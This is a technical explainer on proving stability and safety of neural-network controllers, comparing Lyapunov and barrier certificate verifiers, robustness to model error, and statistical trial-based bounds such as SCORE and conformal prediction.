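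The first stage relies on Zubov's theorem, which describes a V that reaches the exact edge of the region of attraction. One way to build it is to add up the state's distance from the target, raised to some power, over an entire run. The total is infinite if the run never converges, and applying tanh turns it into a number between 0 and 1. For example, a plant whose rate of change is −x + x³ returns to zero from every start between −1 and 1. Adding up x² over the run and applying tanh gives

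V = x²/(2 − x²)

which is 0 at the target and exactly 1 at x = ±1. Li and colleagues train V to approximate such a function. They then draw training states both from inside the estimated region and from where V is close to 1. Random draws would rarely land inside, because the final region for the cart and pole filled less than 1% of the training box. When they replaced this sampling with random draws, no run succeeded.

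### Three kinds of verifier

Chang and colleagues used dReal, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula. Here the formula states that the region contains a state where V does not fall. dReal can handle functions such as tanh and sine because it works to a tolerance δ, which makes the problem decidable, according to the *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025). The tolerance can produce false alarms at states where V falls only slightly, but if dReal finds no violation, none exists.

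Ledesma Martin and Pauli use mixed-integer programming to look for the state at which V rises most. They divide the region into cells and assign a binary variable to each ReLU that could be either on or off within a cell. They replace the plant's equations with linear upper and lower bounds, then solve for the largest change in V. If that is negative, V falls throughout the cell. Because the bounds also allow behavior that the plant can't produce, a cell may fail the check even though V falls throughout it. A quadratic term in V makes the problem harder to solve.

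The third method is bound propagation with branch and bound. Junnarkar and colleagues used it through the box-splitting verifier α,β-CROWN, which computes the bounds for each box layer by layer through the network. In continuous time, the condition multiplies the gradient of V by the plant's rate of change, and bounds on products tend to be loose. Li and colleagues added tighter bounds for the gradients of tanh and sigmoid networks, then compared the verifier's running time with dReal's.

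| Benchmark | States | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path tracking, large steering limit | 2 | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Pendulum, large torque limit | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | no result | 76,443 s |

On the two-state benchmarks, α,β-CROWN was about 30 to 10,000 times faster. Part of the difference may come from its use of graphics processors. Its running time grows steeply with dimension. The cart and pole took 21 hours, about 21,000 times as long as the pendulum.

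### Near the target

Like Junnarkar and colleagues' check, all three methods have difficulty close to the target, where V barely falls. For example, if a plant's state x changes at a rate of −x, then V = x² changes at a rate of −2x². Within 0.07 of the target, this rate is between −0.01 and 0, so a solver with a tolerance of 0.01 can't distinguish a falling V from a constant one.

The simplest solution is again to leave out a small zone. *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (2025) gives the radius of this zone in Chang and colleagues' method as 0.2 for the pendulum. The check therefore doesn't cover a motionless pendulum leaning by up to 11°. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also omit a small zone and note that the result doesn't prove convergence to the target itself.

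Omitting a zone can also hide an error. Li and colleagues found that, in a path-following example, Chang and colleagues' published code forces the steering to zero at the target. A car on a circular path has to keep its wheels turned, so the target is not an equilibrium. If V falls everywhere outside the zone, the car still ends up near the target but can't settle at it. The pendulum example doesn't have this problem, because balancing upright takes no torque.

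Li and colleagues leave out a small level set instead of a ball or box. V decreases just outside this set, so every trajectory from the certified region enters it and stays there. In their examples, the set took up less than 0.1% of the region. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos prove that V decreases all the way to the target. They linearize the plant at the target, choose the quadratic part of V so that V must decrease there, and bound the linearization error. This gives a ball in which V provably decreases, and dReal checks everything outside it.

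### The same pendulum since 2019

Chang and colleagues reported regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those from LQR across their examples, including a pendulum. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) used mixed-integer programming on a pendulum whose equations they had replaced with a neural network. The verified region was small, but in simulations with the original equations, the pendulum recovered from starting states outside that region, including some outside the box they had checked.

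Later studies share a benchmark, so their certified regions are easier to compare. Li and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones by Wu and colleagues (2023), Yang and colleagues (2024) and Shi and colleagues (2024). The large torque limit is 8.15 times the largest torque gravity exerts on the pendulum, and the small one is 1.02 times. Ledesma Martin and Pauli used the large limit. The table shows average areas in radians times radians per second.

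| Method | Large torque limit | Small torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 61 | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues | 71 | 217 |
| Shi and colleagues | 488 | 306 |
| Li and colleagues | 2,947 | 1,169 |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | 821 | not tested |

A stronger motor can produce any torque a weaker one can, so its largest achievable region of attraction must be at least as big. Yet the method of Yang and colleagues certified a region three times as large with the weaker motor. The smaller region certified for the stronger motor must therefore be due more to the method than to the pendulum.

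Much of the later growth in certified regions comes from searching larger boxes. Ledesma Martin and Pauli trained on a box with an area of 576, and their best type of V certified an average area of 132 within it. They then checked successive rings outside the box without retraining, which raised the average to 821. Li and colleagues enlarged the box during training, in one example to ±30 radians and ±120 radians per second.

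These areas also count some physical positions more than once. A full turn brings a pendulum back to the same position, but these policies treat the two angles as different states. The part of Li and colleagues' box that spans one full turn has an area of about 1,508, so a region of 2,947 must cover some positions repeatedly. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) avoids this by giving the networks the sine and cosine of the angle. In its pendulum example, where the motor's effectiveness varies, the estimated region covered every angle and was much larger than one from sum-of-squares optimization.

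The form of V also affects the size of the certified region. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's best V for the pendulum lies between two quadratic functions by construction, which prevents its level sets from becoming long and thin. In a single run with tighter limits on their shape, the region grew to 1,511. A neural V can represent more shapes than a quadratic one, but training doesn't always find a better one. On a path-tracking car, a plain quadratic V certified a region of 55.8 on average after expansion, compared with 24.2 for the best neural V.

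### Six and twelve states

For the planar quadrotor, which has six states, Li and colleagues report a region of attraction with an average volume 150,000 times that of the best earlier one. A region about seven times as wide in each of the six dimensions would be roughly that much larger. The evidence is weaker than for the pendulum, because they tested the full region only by running an optimizer to search for violations, which found none.

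The one result proved for this quadrotor is that no trajectory can leave the region enclosed by the level set V = 0.2, because V always decreases in a thin shell just outside it. The proof took 58 hours and does not show that trajectories inside the region reach the target.

For a full quadrotor with twelve state variables, longer searches often still found states where V rises. Li and colleagues therefore simulated the policy from more than a million starting states in the estimated region, and every run converged. These simulations are evidence that the policy converges from that region, but V does not certify it.

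In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a shared Lyapunov benchmark that also uses a six-state planar quadrotor. Each problem is to determine whether V decreases everywhere in a random ring between two of its level sets. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network to avoid trigonometric functions, and the complete model has 275 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team reports that a new method of discarding parts of a box can more than halve the running time of verifying neural Lyapunov functions.

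### Barrier certificates: staying below a limit

Operators sometimes care less about whether a plant reaches its target than about whether it ever crosses a limit. A barrier certificate is a function B that meets three conditions:

- B is zero or negative at every permitted starting state.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- No trajectory takes B from zero or below to a positive value.

Unlike V, B doesn't have to decrease everywhere, and the loop doesn't have to converge. Under a constant disturbance of 1.5, the scalar loop never settles, but any start between 0 and 2.5 stays in that range forever. A loop that converges may still overshoot a limit on the way. To use a Lyapunov function as a barrier, the engineer must choose a level set that contains no unsafe states. The quadrotor proof for V = 0.2 is in effect a barrier certificate, with B = V − 0.2.

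The uncooled exothermic tank from the previous section gives an example with a temperature limit. Let T be the temperature in kelvins, F the feed temperature and c the fraction of the reactant that has not yet reacted. With time in minutes and k as the reaction's rate constant,

- rate of change of T = F − T + 100kc
- rate of change of c = 1 − c − kc

The unreacted part can still warm the tank by up to 100c degrees. To prove that the tank never exceeds 400 K, take B = T + 100c − 400. B is positive whenever T is above 400, as the second condition requires. Adding the first equation to 100 times the second cancels the reaction terms:

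rate of change of B = (F − 300) − B

If the feed is never warmer than 300 K, this rate is at most −B, so a negative B can rise towards zero but never cross it. The tank therefore stays at or below 400 K from every start where T + 100c is at most 400. These starts include the target of 350 K with half of the reactant left.

This proof holds for any policy that stays within the feed limit, including an untested neural network, and for any reaction rate. But if the feed can reach 305 K, the proven temperature limit rises to 405 K. The proof also doesn't show that the policy controls the reactor well, because the tank could run away from 350 K to its hot steady state at 397 K without violating the certificate.

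The same function can't be used to prove a limit of 380 K. It allows the state T = 380 with c = 0.2, where the reaction heats the tank by 191 K per minute and a 300 K feed cools it by only 80 K per minute. A certificate for 380 K would have to exclude states that are both hot and rich in reactant, and take the policy into account. Learning is a suitable way to find such a function.

The 2025 competition included cersyve, a benchmark for learned safety certificates. Its networks combine the certificate with the policy and a model of the plant, for control tasks with two to six state variables. The verifier has to decide whether two properties hold throughout a bounded set of states: the certificate's safe set respects the limits, and no trajectory leaves it. The table shows how six tools did on the 12 problems.

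| Tool | Certificates proved | Violations found | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| CORA | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Half of these learned certificates were therefore invalid. The benchmark supplies two networks for each task, one after initial training and one after further tuning. If only the tuned networks were valid, that would explain the even split. The choice of tool also matters, because NNV proved none of the six valid certificates.

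CORA's incorrect answer shows that a proof is only as reliable as the software that produces it. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the two computers rounded numbers differently. One of their suggestions is that future competitions require tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

### What the proofs assume

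Most of these policies read every state directly. A real pendulum may have only an angle sensor, in which case software has to estimate the angular velocity. The estimation error adds states that V also has to cover. An estimator for all six states of the planar quadrotor would double the number of states to twelve, and Li and colleagues could not produce a formal proof for twelve states. Yang and colleagues' formulation also covers policies that work from partial measurements.

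The proofs described so far also assume that no random disturbance acts on the plant. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, replace certainty with a probability. If V falls on average everywhere in the level set V < c except at the target, a start at x converges without leaving the set with a probability of at least

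1 − V(x)/c

A start where V is a tenth of c has at least a 90% chance, but near the edge the bound is close to zero. The formula requires the noise to vanish at the target, so it doesn't cover a constant background disturbance such as sensor noise. A weaker version still applies in that case if V falls on average by at least some fixed amount outside a smaller level set. The same expression then bounds the probability that the state reaches the smaller set without first leaving the larger one.

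A certified region may also be much smaller than the true region of attraction, as Dai and colleagues' simulations showed. The numerical results in *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) likewise indicate a larger region than the guaranteed one. A start outside the certified region may therefore still be safe. Simulation can help narrow down the true region, because any start from which a run diverges must lie outside it. For starts that are neither certified nor known to diverge, the engineer has only individual runs as evidence.

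Finally, each proof applies to a model, not the plant. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's pendulum model advances in steps of 0.05 seconds and holds the angular velocity constant during each step. Their checks extend on average to about 28 radians per second. At that speed, the pendulum turns 1.4 radians, or 81°, in one step. The torque from gravity changes considerably over that angle, but the model uses only its value at the start of the step. A certificate that is correct for the model could therefore be wrong for a real pendulum at such speeds.

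## A levitated iron ball: certificates when the plant model is uncertain

A certificate proves that V falls along the trajectories of a model. On the real plant, V changes by the same amount plus the effect of the model's error. V therefore also falls on the real plant wherever its fall in the model is larger than the error's largest possible effect.

The scalar loop from the opening section shows what this costs. Let V = |x|, and let the real plant follow next x = 0.8x + u + e, where the error e can take any value between −0.3 and 0.3 at each sample. In the model, |x| falls by 0.5|x| per sample up to |x| = 2, by at least 1 between 2 and 2.6, and by 4.4 − 0.7|x| beyond that. The error can cancel at most 0.3 of this, so |x| still falls on the real plant if

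0.5|x| > 0.3 and 4.4 − 0.7|x| > 0.3

The first condition holds above 0.6 and the second below 5.86. The certified range therefore shrinks from 6.29 to 5.86, and the state converges only to within 0.6 of the target. Inside this residual zone |x| may rise, but its next value is at most 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the state can't leave.

| Largest error per sample | Certified starts, up to | Residual zone, up to |
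|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.29 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 5.86 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 4.86 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.14 | 2.5 |
| 2.2 | none | none |

With an error of 2.2, the state can jump from inside the residual zone to beyond the outer limit, so no start is safe.

The certificate has to allow for the worst error at every sample. A constant error of 0.3 holds x at 0.6, but the region of attraction then runs from −6.17 to 6.40. The state can escape from just beyond 5.86 only if the error changes sign at every sample, in step with x.

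In continuous time, an error of size ε in the plant's rate of change adds at most ‖∇V‖·ε to the rate of change of V, where ‖∇V‖ is the steepness of V. The proof still holds wherever V falls faster than ‖∇V‖·ε in the model. Multiplying V by a constant doesn't help, because it scales the rate of decrease and the error bound by the same factor.

The residual zone disappears if the error shrinks fast enough near the target. Suppose the actuator in the scalar loop is wrong by up to 10% of the command. Near zero the command is −0.3x, so the error is at most 0.03|x|, far less than the fall of 0.5|x|. Every start up to 5.09 then converges to the target itself. With a single error bound for the whole region, which would have to be 0.83, an engineer could prove convergence only to within 1.67 of the target.

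Junnarkar and colleagues certified a simulated pendulum against an unknown actuator error of up to 25% of the command. Even before adversarial training, their verifier certified a region with an area of 6.0 rad²/s, compared with 0.80 rad²/s for a matrix inequality.

### Learning to levitate the ball from 50 samples

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, from August 2026, describes how to obtain the model, the policy and V from recorded data. One example is an iron ball hanging below an electromagnet. The system's three states are the magnetic flux in the coil, the gap between magnet and ball, and the ball's momentum. The policy sets the coil voltage to keep the gap at 7 mm. If the ball drops slightly, the wider gap weakens the flux, and the ball drops further. With the published parameters, a small deviation doubles about every 14 milliseconds at constant voltage.

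The experimenters ran the whole study in simulation. They drew 50 random combinations of state and voltage, with gaps within 1.5 mm of the target and voltages within 2 V of the value that holds the ball still. For each one they recorded the exact rate of change of every state variable. Such data would be harder to collect on a physical rig, where they would first need a working controller to keep the ball in the air and would usually have to estimate the rates from noisy measurements.

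The method assumes that each rate of change is a weighted sum of known terms. The six terms here are the deviations of flux, gap, momentum and voltage, the product of the flux and gap deviations, and the square of the flux deviation. Only the 18 weights are unknown. Without noise, least squares recovers them exactly if the six terms vary independently in the data. Data recorded while a controller is running may not meet this condition. In the scalar loop near its target, u is always −0.3x, so next x = 1.1x + 2u fits the data just as well as the true next x = 0.8x + u.

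The iron ball's model therefore has no error if the list of terms is complete. The list can include unnecessary terms, which makes an omission less likely. But if the iron saturated magnetically and no listed term described this, the fit would give the wrong weights and the certificate would not account for the resulting error.

The policy and V are networks with 80 hidden neurons each, and both output zero at the target by construction. As in the previous section, training uses counterexamples, here found by two search algorithms. The solver dReal then checks the Lyapunov conditions over a box that extends 1.5 mm either side of the target gap, with similar limits on flux and momentum. The check leaves out a ball around the target, of radius 0.04 when each state is scaled to run from −1 to 1, and it found no violation.

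For the inner ball, the experimenters linearized the loop and bounded the remaining curvature. If that bound holds, the loop converges from any ball of radius below 0.0617, which is enough to cover 0.04. However, they estimated the bound from densely sampled states instead of proving it, and the argument also uses it slightly outside the ball they sampled. This last step is therefore strong numerical evidence, not a proof, though the conclusion would still hold if the curvature were about 50% larger than the samples showed.

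The guaranteed region is a level set of V that fits inside the box. The experimenters also computed the region where V decreases, which is larger than the level set at zero momentum. They conclude that the true region of attraction is larger than the guaranteed one. That is plausible, but a decreasing V alone doesn't prove it. They plotted one run, which started 1 mm from the target gap and converged.

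### Adding noise to the data

A second version of the method allows for noise in the recorded rates of change, though not in the states. The experimenter supplies a bound on the total noise, and the proof must hold for every set of weights consistent with the data. This adds two penalty terms to the decrease condition. The terms that the weights multiply all go to zero at the target, so errors in the weights matter less near it, and the policy can still make the system converge to the target itself.

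The experimenters tested this version on a simulated pendulum, again with 50 samples, and with errors of up to 0.01 in each rate. dReal confirmed the stricter condition outside a small ball. With 1,000 samples, the condition was harder to meet, but the experimenters could still certify the loop. The difficulty increased because the bound on total noise grows with the square root of the number of samples. It grows this way because it covers the case where all the errors push in the same direction instead of averaging out.

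### Where the error bound comes from

A natural source is the residuals, the differences between the model's predictions and data held back from the fit. They measure the error only at the recorded points. *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control* (2025) gives a statistical bound of this kind for a V learned from the motion of two robot joints. Using 499 unseen samples, it bounds the failure rate of V's condition at 7.39%. A Lyapunov proof requires that rate to be zero. The paper adds that noise in the measured state can undermine the learned proof.

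To cover the gaps between samples, an engineer needs a limit on how fast the error can change. Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, use Lipschitz constants, which are upper limits on the slopes of a function. If α is the largest residual, δ the greatest distance from any point to its nearest sample, and K₁ and K₂ the Lipschitz constants of the plant and the model, then

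error ≤ α + (K₁ + K₂)·δ

For a simulated robot following a path, the constants are 45 and 108, δ is 0.0001 and α is 0.007, so the error is at most 0.0223. The largest error the proof allows is 0.0226, which is the required fall of 0.1 divided by V's largest slope of 4.43. The proof therefore succeeds, but the error bound is only about 1% below the limit. Over two thirds of that bound comes from the distance between samples.

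Samples that close together are very hard to collect. The robot has two state variables, each sampled state lies within 0.8 of the target, and the input ranges from −5 to 5. Covering every combination of state and input to within 0.0001 takes at least 4.8 trillion samples. Even if the samples only have to cover the actions that the final policy takes, the minimum is 64 million, or almost 18 hours at a thousand per second. Zhou and colleagues also assume that K₁ is known, but they calculated it from the equations of the plant, which their method treats as unknown.

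That constant has to come from physical knowledge, because data can only show that it is at least as large as the steepest slope observed. Suppose engineers record the scalar plant between −4 and 4, where it follows next x = 0.8x + u exactly. Beyond 4, the 0.8x term stays at 3.2. Every residual is zero, including those on held-out data from the same runs. The engineers add an allowance of 0.3 anyway and certify all starting points up to 5.86. But at 5.5 the model is wrong by 1.2, four times the allowance, and the loop diverges from there, with x going to −6.15, 7.78 and −11.84.

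If the engineers had known from the plant's physics that this slope always lies between 0 and 0.8, they could have avoided the mistake. The error could then grow by at most 0.8 for each unit beyond 4, which reduces the certified range to 5.07, where the true region of attraction also ends. The recorded data could not have supplied the limit, because the slope was 0.8 throughout. Data from normal operation often have this weakness, since a good controller keeps the plant away from the states that a large disturbance would push it into.

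### Bounds that vary with the state, and a robot dog

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) lets the error bound depend on the state. The simulated pendulum has an unknown torque that varies over time and friction that grows with speed. The method certified about 75% of the state space with its largest network, compared with 23% for LQR and 29% for Chang and colleagues' neural method. The proof does not require V to decrease when the state is within 0.3 of the upright position, so it guarantees convergence only to a level set around that zone. In simulations from 200 starts on the edge of the certified region, the pendulum took 9.65 seconds on average to settle within 0.05 of the upright position.

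With the wider guarantee, checking that V falls took less than a second for the pendulum, about 8 minutes for a planar quadrotor with six states, and 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight. Wei and colleagues emphasize that their method doesn't certify an unknown plant. They leave finding the error bound to a separate study of the plant. If the bound holds with 95% probability, for example, so does the guarantee.

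*ContractionPPO* (2026) tests a policy with a learned contraction certificate on a Unitree Go1, a dog-sized four-legged robot. Contraction means that trajectories from different starting points approach each other exponentially. The policy was trained in simulation and then run on the real robot on a moving platform. The paper's theory predicts that a bounded difference between simulator and robot reduces the certified margin gradually. Successful runs show that the policy can work on the robot, but the proof applies to the robot only if that difference stays within the bound.

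Some errors are too large to treat this way. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a continuous-time proof may not hold under slow sampling, communication delay or errors in the estimated state, and calls claims of unconditional stability based on a learned certificate too broad. In the scalar loop, x goes from 5 to −4.1 in one sample. A policy that receives its measurement one sample late then outputs −8.1 instead of 5.85. That is an error of almost 14, and the certificate covers errors only up to about 2.2.

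## From two to 500 dimensions: what a finite number of trials can show

An engineer needs a model and a bound on its error to obtain a certificate, but not to run trials. The tester runs the control loop on hardware or in a detailed simulator and counts the failures. If there are none, the tester can put an upper limit on how often the loop fails.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that every trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. All N trials then succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. If this is below 5% for some value of p, a clean record would take unusual luck, so the tester rules that value out. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)^N = 0.05, or

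p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

With 95% confidence, the failure probability is no higher than this. For large N, the bound is close to 3/N.

| Trials without a failure | Failure probability at most |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

In Turchetta and colleagues' hardware experiment, the controller trained for reward and gain margin balanced the pendulum in all five runs with 9 g added. Five successes can't rule out a 45% failure rate, but the runs are more useful for comparing two controllers. The controller trained only for reward failed all five of its runs. If both were equally reliable, five failures in ten runs would all fall on that controller only once in 252 times.

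A test can still bound the failure probability p if some runs fail. The tester can allow k failures and rule out every value of p that would make k or fewer failures too unlikely. To show that p is at most 5%, the tester needs 59 runs with no failures, 93 with one or 124 with two, and has to fix the number of runs in advance.

Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2019), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, used this approach on neural networks that steer a simulated towing kite. The kite must stay above 100 m but pulls hardest close to that limit. They trained four networks to imitate a predictive controller, with safety margins of 0, 2, 4 and 6 m above the limit, and simulated the same 1,388 one-minute flights with each. The networks broke the limit in 728, 8, 3 and 1 flights respectively. The test allowed violations in up to three flights, so the networks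 with 4 and 6 m margins passed, which bounds their violation probability at 2% with 99.9999% confidence. The 4 m margin reduced the average pull by only 1.5%.

Each flight depended on hundreds of random numbers, because the simulated turbulence changed every 0.15 seconds. Having so many random numbers didn't increase the number of flights needed, which depends only on the required probability and confidence, the number of failures allowed and the number of networks compared.

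### Independent trials under the conditions of use

One run is one trial, however many measurements it contains. Repeating a deterministic simulation from the same start adds no information, and hardware runs on the same day share friction and sensor calibration. If 60 runs consist of 12 groups of five, and all the runs in a group always have the same outcome, the tester has only 12 independent trials. If no run fails, the upper bound on the failure probability is then 22% instead of 5%. Continuous hours on a running plant raise the same problem.

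The trials must also come from the conditions in which the controller will work. The scalar loop from the opening section diverges from any start beyond 6.29. It fails in 0.17% of runs if the starts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and in 11.6% if the standard deviation is 4, so a bound from the narrower distribution would be badly wrong for the wider one. Karg and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only for the distributions they assumed. They tested the network with the 4 m margin on three other distributions and counted 1, 1 and 3 violations in 1,388 flights, so in this case the exact distribution mattered little.

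The policy has to stay fixed as well. Suppose a team tests each version with 59 runs, retrains after any failure and stops at the first version that completes all its runs without one. If every version fails 5% of the time, each has about a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 63%. The correction that Karg and colleagues used for their four networks divides the permitted error by the number of candidates. With 20 versions, each would need 117 runs instead of 59.

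Finally, a bound holds only if the plant doesn't change. When Karg and colleagues added a 65-millisecond delay for the computing time of a cheap microcontroller, the network with the 6 m margin broke the limit in 14 of the same 1,388 flights instead of one. The observed rate of 1% was still below the 2% target, but the confidence that the true rate was below 2% fell to about 99.7%. Similarly, an engineer can't simply transfer a bound from a simulator to the machine. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much the risk can differ between two systems, but the bound is tight only if the systems' trajectories stay close together.

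### Small regions and many dimensions

A loop with a low failure probability can still fail every time from a particular start. In the version of the scalar loop with a narrow fault, the policy outputs u = 5 whenever x is between 3.4 and 3.6. With random starts between −6 and 6, about 3.8% of runs diverge, so 59 runs would all succeed about 10% of the time. If the fault were a tenth as wide, they would all succeed 80% of the time. The 5% bound is correct for both faults, even though every run that starts at 3.5 diverges.

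A grid with ten points per axis needs 10ⁿ runs for n state variables. Random sampling avoids this growth because it bounds only the failing share of the volume. In many dimensions, a region with a small share of the volume can still span most of the range of every variable. The bound from 2,995 runs without a failure, started uniformly at random, still allows a failing region with 0.1% of the volume. The last column of the table shows how wide that region would be if it were a box.

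| State variables | Runs for a grid with ten points per axis | Width of the failing region along each axis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1% of the range |
| 2 | 100 | 3.2% |
| 6 | 1 million | 32% |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 56% |
| 500 | 10⁵⁰⁰ | 98.6% |

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), a study of aircraft collision avoidance, concludes that good results in random simulations do not guarantee safe actions in every scenario. It instead uses a network verifier to find a set containing every action the network could take, then computes the probability of safety from a stochastic model of the aircraft.

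### Assumptions that extend samples to every state

Linearity is the most powerful assumption. If a linear loop has n states and its runs from n linearly independent starting states all decay to zero, then by superposition every other run does too. Testing a linear loop with 500 states therefore takes 500 noise-free runs instead of 10⁵⁰⁰.

A Lipschitz bound assumes less, but the number of samples needed still grows quickly with the number of state variables. Suppose that a Lyapunov function V falls at a rate above 1 at every sampled state, and that this rate can change by at most 5 per unit of distance. V then also falls at every state within 0.2 of a sample. If each state variable ranges over an interval of length 2, a regular grid needs 5 samples to cover all states for one variable, 64 for two, 4.8 million for six and about 10¹⁵ for twelve.

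Monotonicity can reduce the number of runs needed to one or two. In the heated tank from the reactor section, a lower flow or a stronger heater always reduces the gain margin, so if the loop is stable at the lowest flow with the strongest heater, it is stable for every other combination in the range. In some plants, a run that starts higher than another in every state variable also stays higher. Two runs from the lowest and highest corners then enclose every run that starts between them, whatever the number of states. The engineer has to justify monotonicity from the physics, since it can fail even in simple loops. For example, the lightly damped mass in the pendulum section was unstable at a delay of 1 second but stable at a delay of 4 seconds.

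A proof can also let a finite run establish stability for all later time. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) trained a network to imitate a predictive controller on a simulated stirred-tank reactor. They designed the original controller to tolerate any input error up to 0.0051. A run passed only if the network's error stayed within that tolerance until the state entered a small region around the target, where a simpler controller with a stability proof takes over. Of 34,980 runs from random starts, 99.87% passed. Using Hoeffding's inequality, they concluded with 99% confidence that at least 99% of starts are safe. That inequality is simple but loose, and the binomial calculation used for the kite gives a lower bound of about 99.8% from the same counts.

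### SCORE: estimating the worst violation

Training a network with a limited Lipschitz constant only moves the exponential growth into the sampling, according to Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*. Their method looks for the states where the Lyapunov condition comes closest to failing and estimates how bad the worst one could be. It has six steps:

1. Choose a candidate V and a level set to certify. Leave out a small inner level set, where a separate local analysis must prove that V falls.
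2. Start many searches at random states in the remaining region. Each search follows the gradient towards higher values of dV/dt, with random noise added at every step, and returns to the region if it leaves.
3. Record dV/dt at the end of each search. Divide the searches into equal blocks and keep only the largest value from each block.
4. Fit a generalized extreme value distribution to these maxima. It describes the largest values of big samples, much as the normal distribution describes averages, and has a location μ, a scale σ and a shape ξ. If ξ is negative, the distribution ends at μ − σ/ξ, which estimates the highest dV/dt anywhere in the region.
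5. Resample the block maxima with replacement, repeat the fit many times, and take a high percentile of the estimated endpoints as the upper confidence bound.
6. Accept the level set if this bound is negative and the maxima fit the distribution well enough. Reject it if any search finds a state where V rises. Use binary search to find the largest level set that passes.

For example, if μ = −0.5, σ = 0.05 and ξ = −0.25, the estimated endpoint is −0.3, and V appears to fall everywhere. If ξ is −0.08 instead, the endpoint is +0.125, and the method rejects the level set even if V fell at every sampled state.

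Zanotta and colleagues first tested the method on the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, a two-state system whose exact region of attraction is known. Sum-of-squares optimization certified 95% of that region, and SCORE, using the same V, certified 83% at 99% confidence. The sum-of-squares proof shows that the additional 12% of the region was also safe, so the gap is due to SCORE's statistical bound. With a simpler V of its own, SCORE certified only 37%, so on this problem the choice of V mattered more than how it was checked.

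The second test compared how large a system each method could handle within 10 minutes. Combinations of neural Lyapunov functions and formal solvers reached between 2 and 10 dimensions, and sum-of-squares optimization reached 20. SCORE accepted a 500-dimensional system at a nominal confidence of 99.99%. The researchers had constructed that system to be stable, and because it was linear, computing its eigenvalues would have determined its stability exactly, without sampling. The test shows that the procedure runs at this size and accepts a stable system, but not that it would detect a small violation in a nonlinear one.

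The extrapolation also becomes more sensitive to errors in the fitted shape as the dimension grows. Zanotta and colleagues prove that if dV/dt has an ordinary rounded peak, the shape parameter ξ is −2/n for n states. With two states, the endpoint lies one scale unit σ above the location μ. With 500 states, ξ is −0.004 and the endpoint lies 250 units above. If the fit gave −0.024 instead, the estimated distance would fall to 42 units, so an error of 0.02 in ξ could hide a violation.

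Zanotta and colleagues describe the result as a "conditional statistical certificate". It depends on adequate mixing, meaning that the searches have run long enough to visit all the important parts of the region in the right proportions. Without a proven limit on how long this takes, the stated confidence is only nominal. A good fit to the distribution doesn't prove that the searches covered the region. In the scalar loop with the narrow fault, |x| rises only inside the fault, and its behavior elsewhere doesn't indicate where the fault is. A gradient-following search could easily miss a similar fault with steep sides in a continuous system.

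SCORE also samples a known model, and each sample requires only the model's equations and their gradients, so a computer can collect enormous numbers of them. An experimenter can't put a physical plant in a chosen 500-dimensional state and read off dV/dt, so SCORE's results don't show how many hardware trials such a plant would need.

### Scenario and conformal methods

Other statistical methods simulate complete runs of the closed loop. The scenario approach, which began as a way to design controllers, enforces a requirement at N random conditions instead of all possible ones. A theorem then bounds the probability that a new condition will violate the requirement. The number of samples needed for design grows with the number of quantities to choose. When the method is used to test a finished controller, it reduces to the binomial calculation.

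Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, applied it to three simulated cars that must avoid one another, a system with nine state variables. A network estimates how close the cars will come under the best steering, which also determines the policy. States with a high enough estimate form the supposedly safe set, from which the test draws random starts. If 3,684,118 runs all succeed, at least 99.999% of the set is safe, with a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that this bound is wrong. Accepting some failures let Lin and Bansal certify a set 45% larger, but lowered the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974%.

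Conformal prediction gives each run a score, such as the smallest distance between any two cars. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, a new run is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores. It therefore has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being worse than all N earlier runs, or 1.7% after 59 runs. This is lower than the 5% in the first table because it is an average over all possible sets of 59 runs, whereas the zero-failure bound must hold for 95% of them. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) meets the exchangeability condition by drawing the start and the disturbances independently for every run.

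For the three cars, Lin and Bansal counted 731 failures in 3,684,118 runs. Their conformal calculation gives a safe share of at least 99.979% with 90% confidence. They also proved that the standard form of conformal prediction, which uses separate data for calibration, reduces to the scenario approach, so applying both to the same runs adds no certainty.

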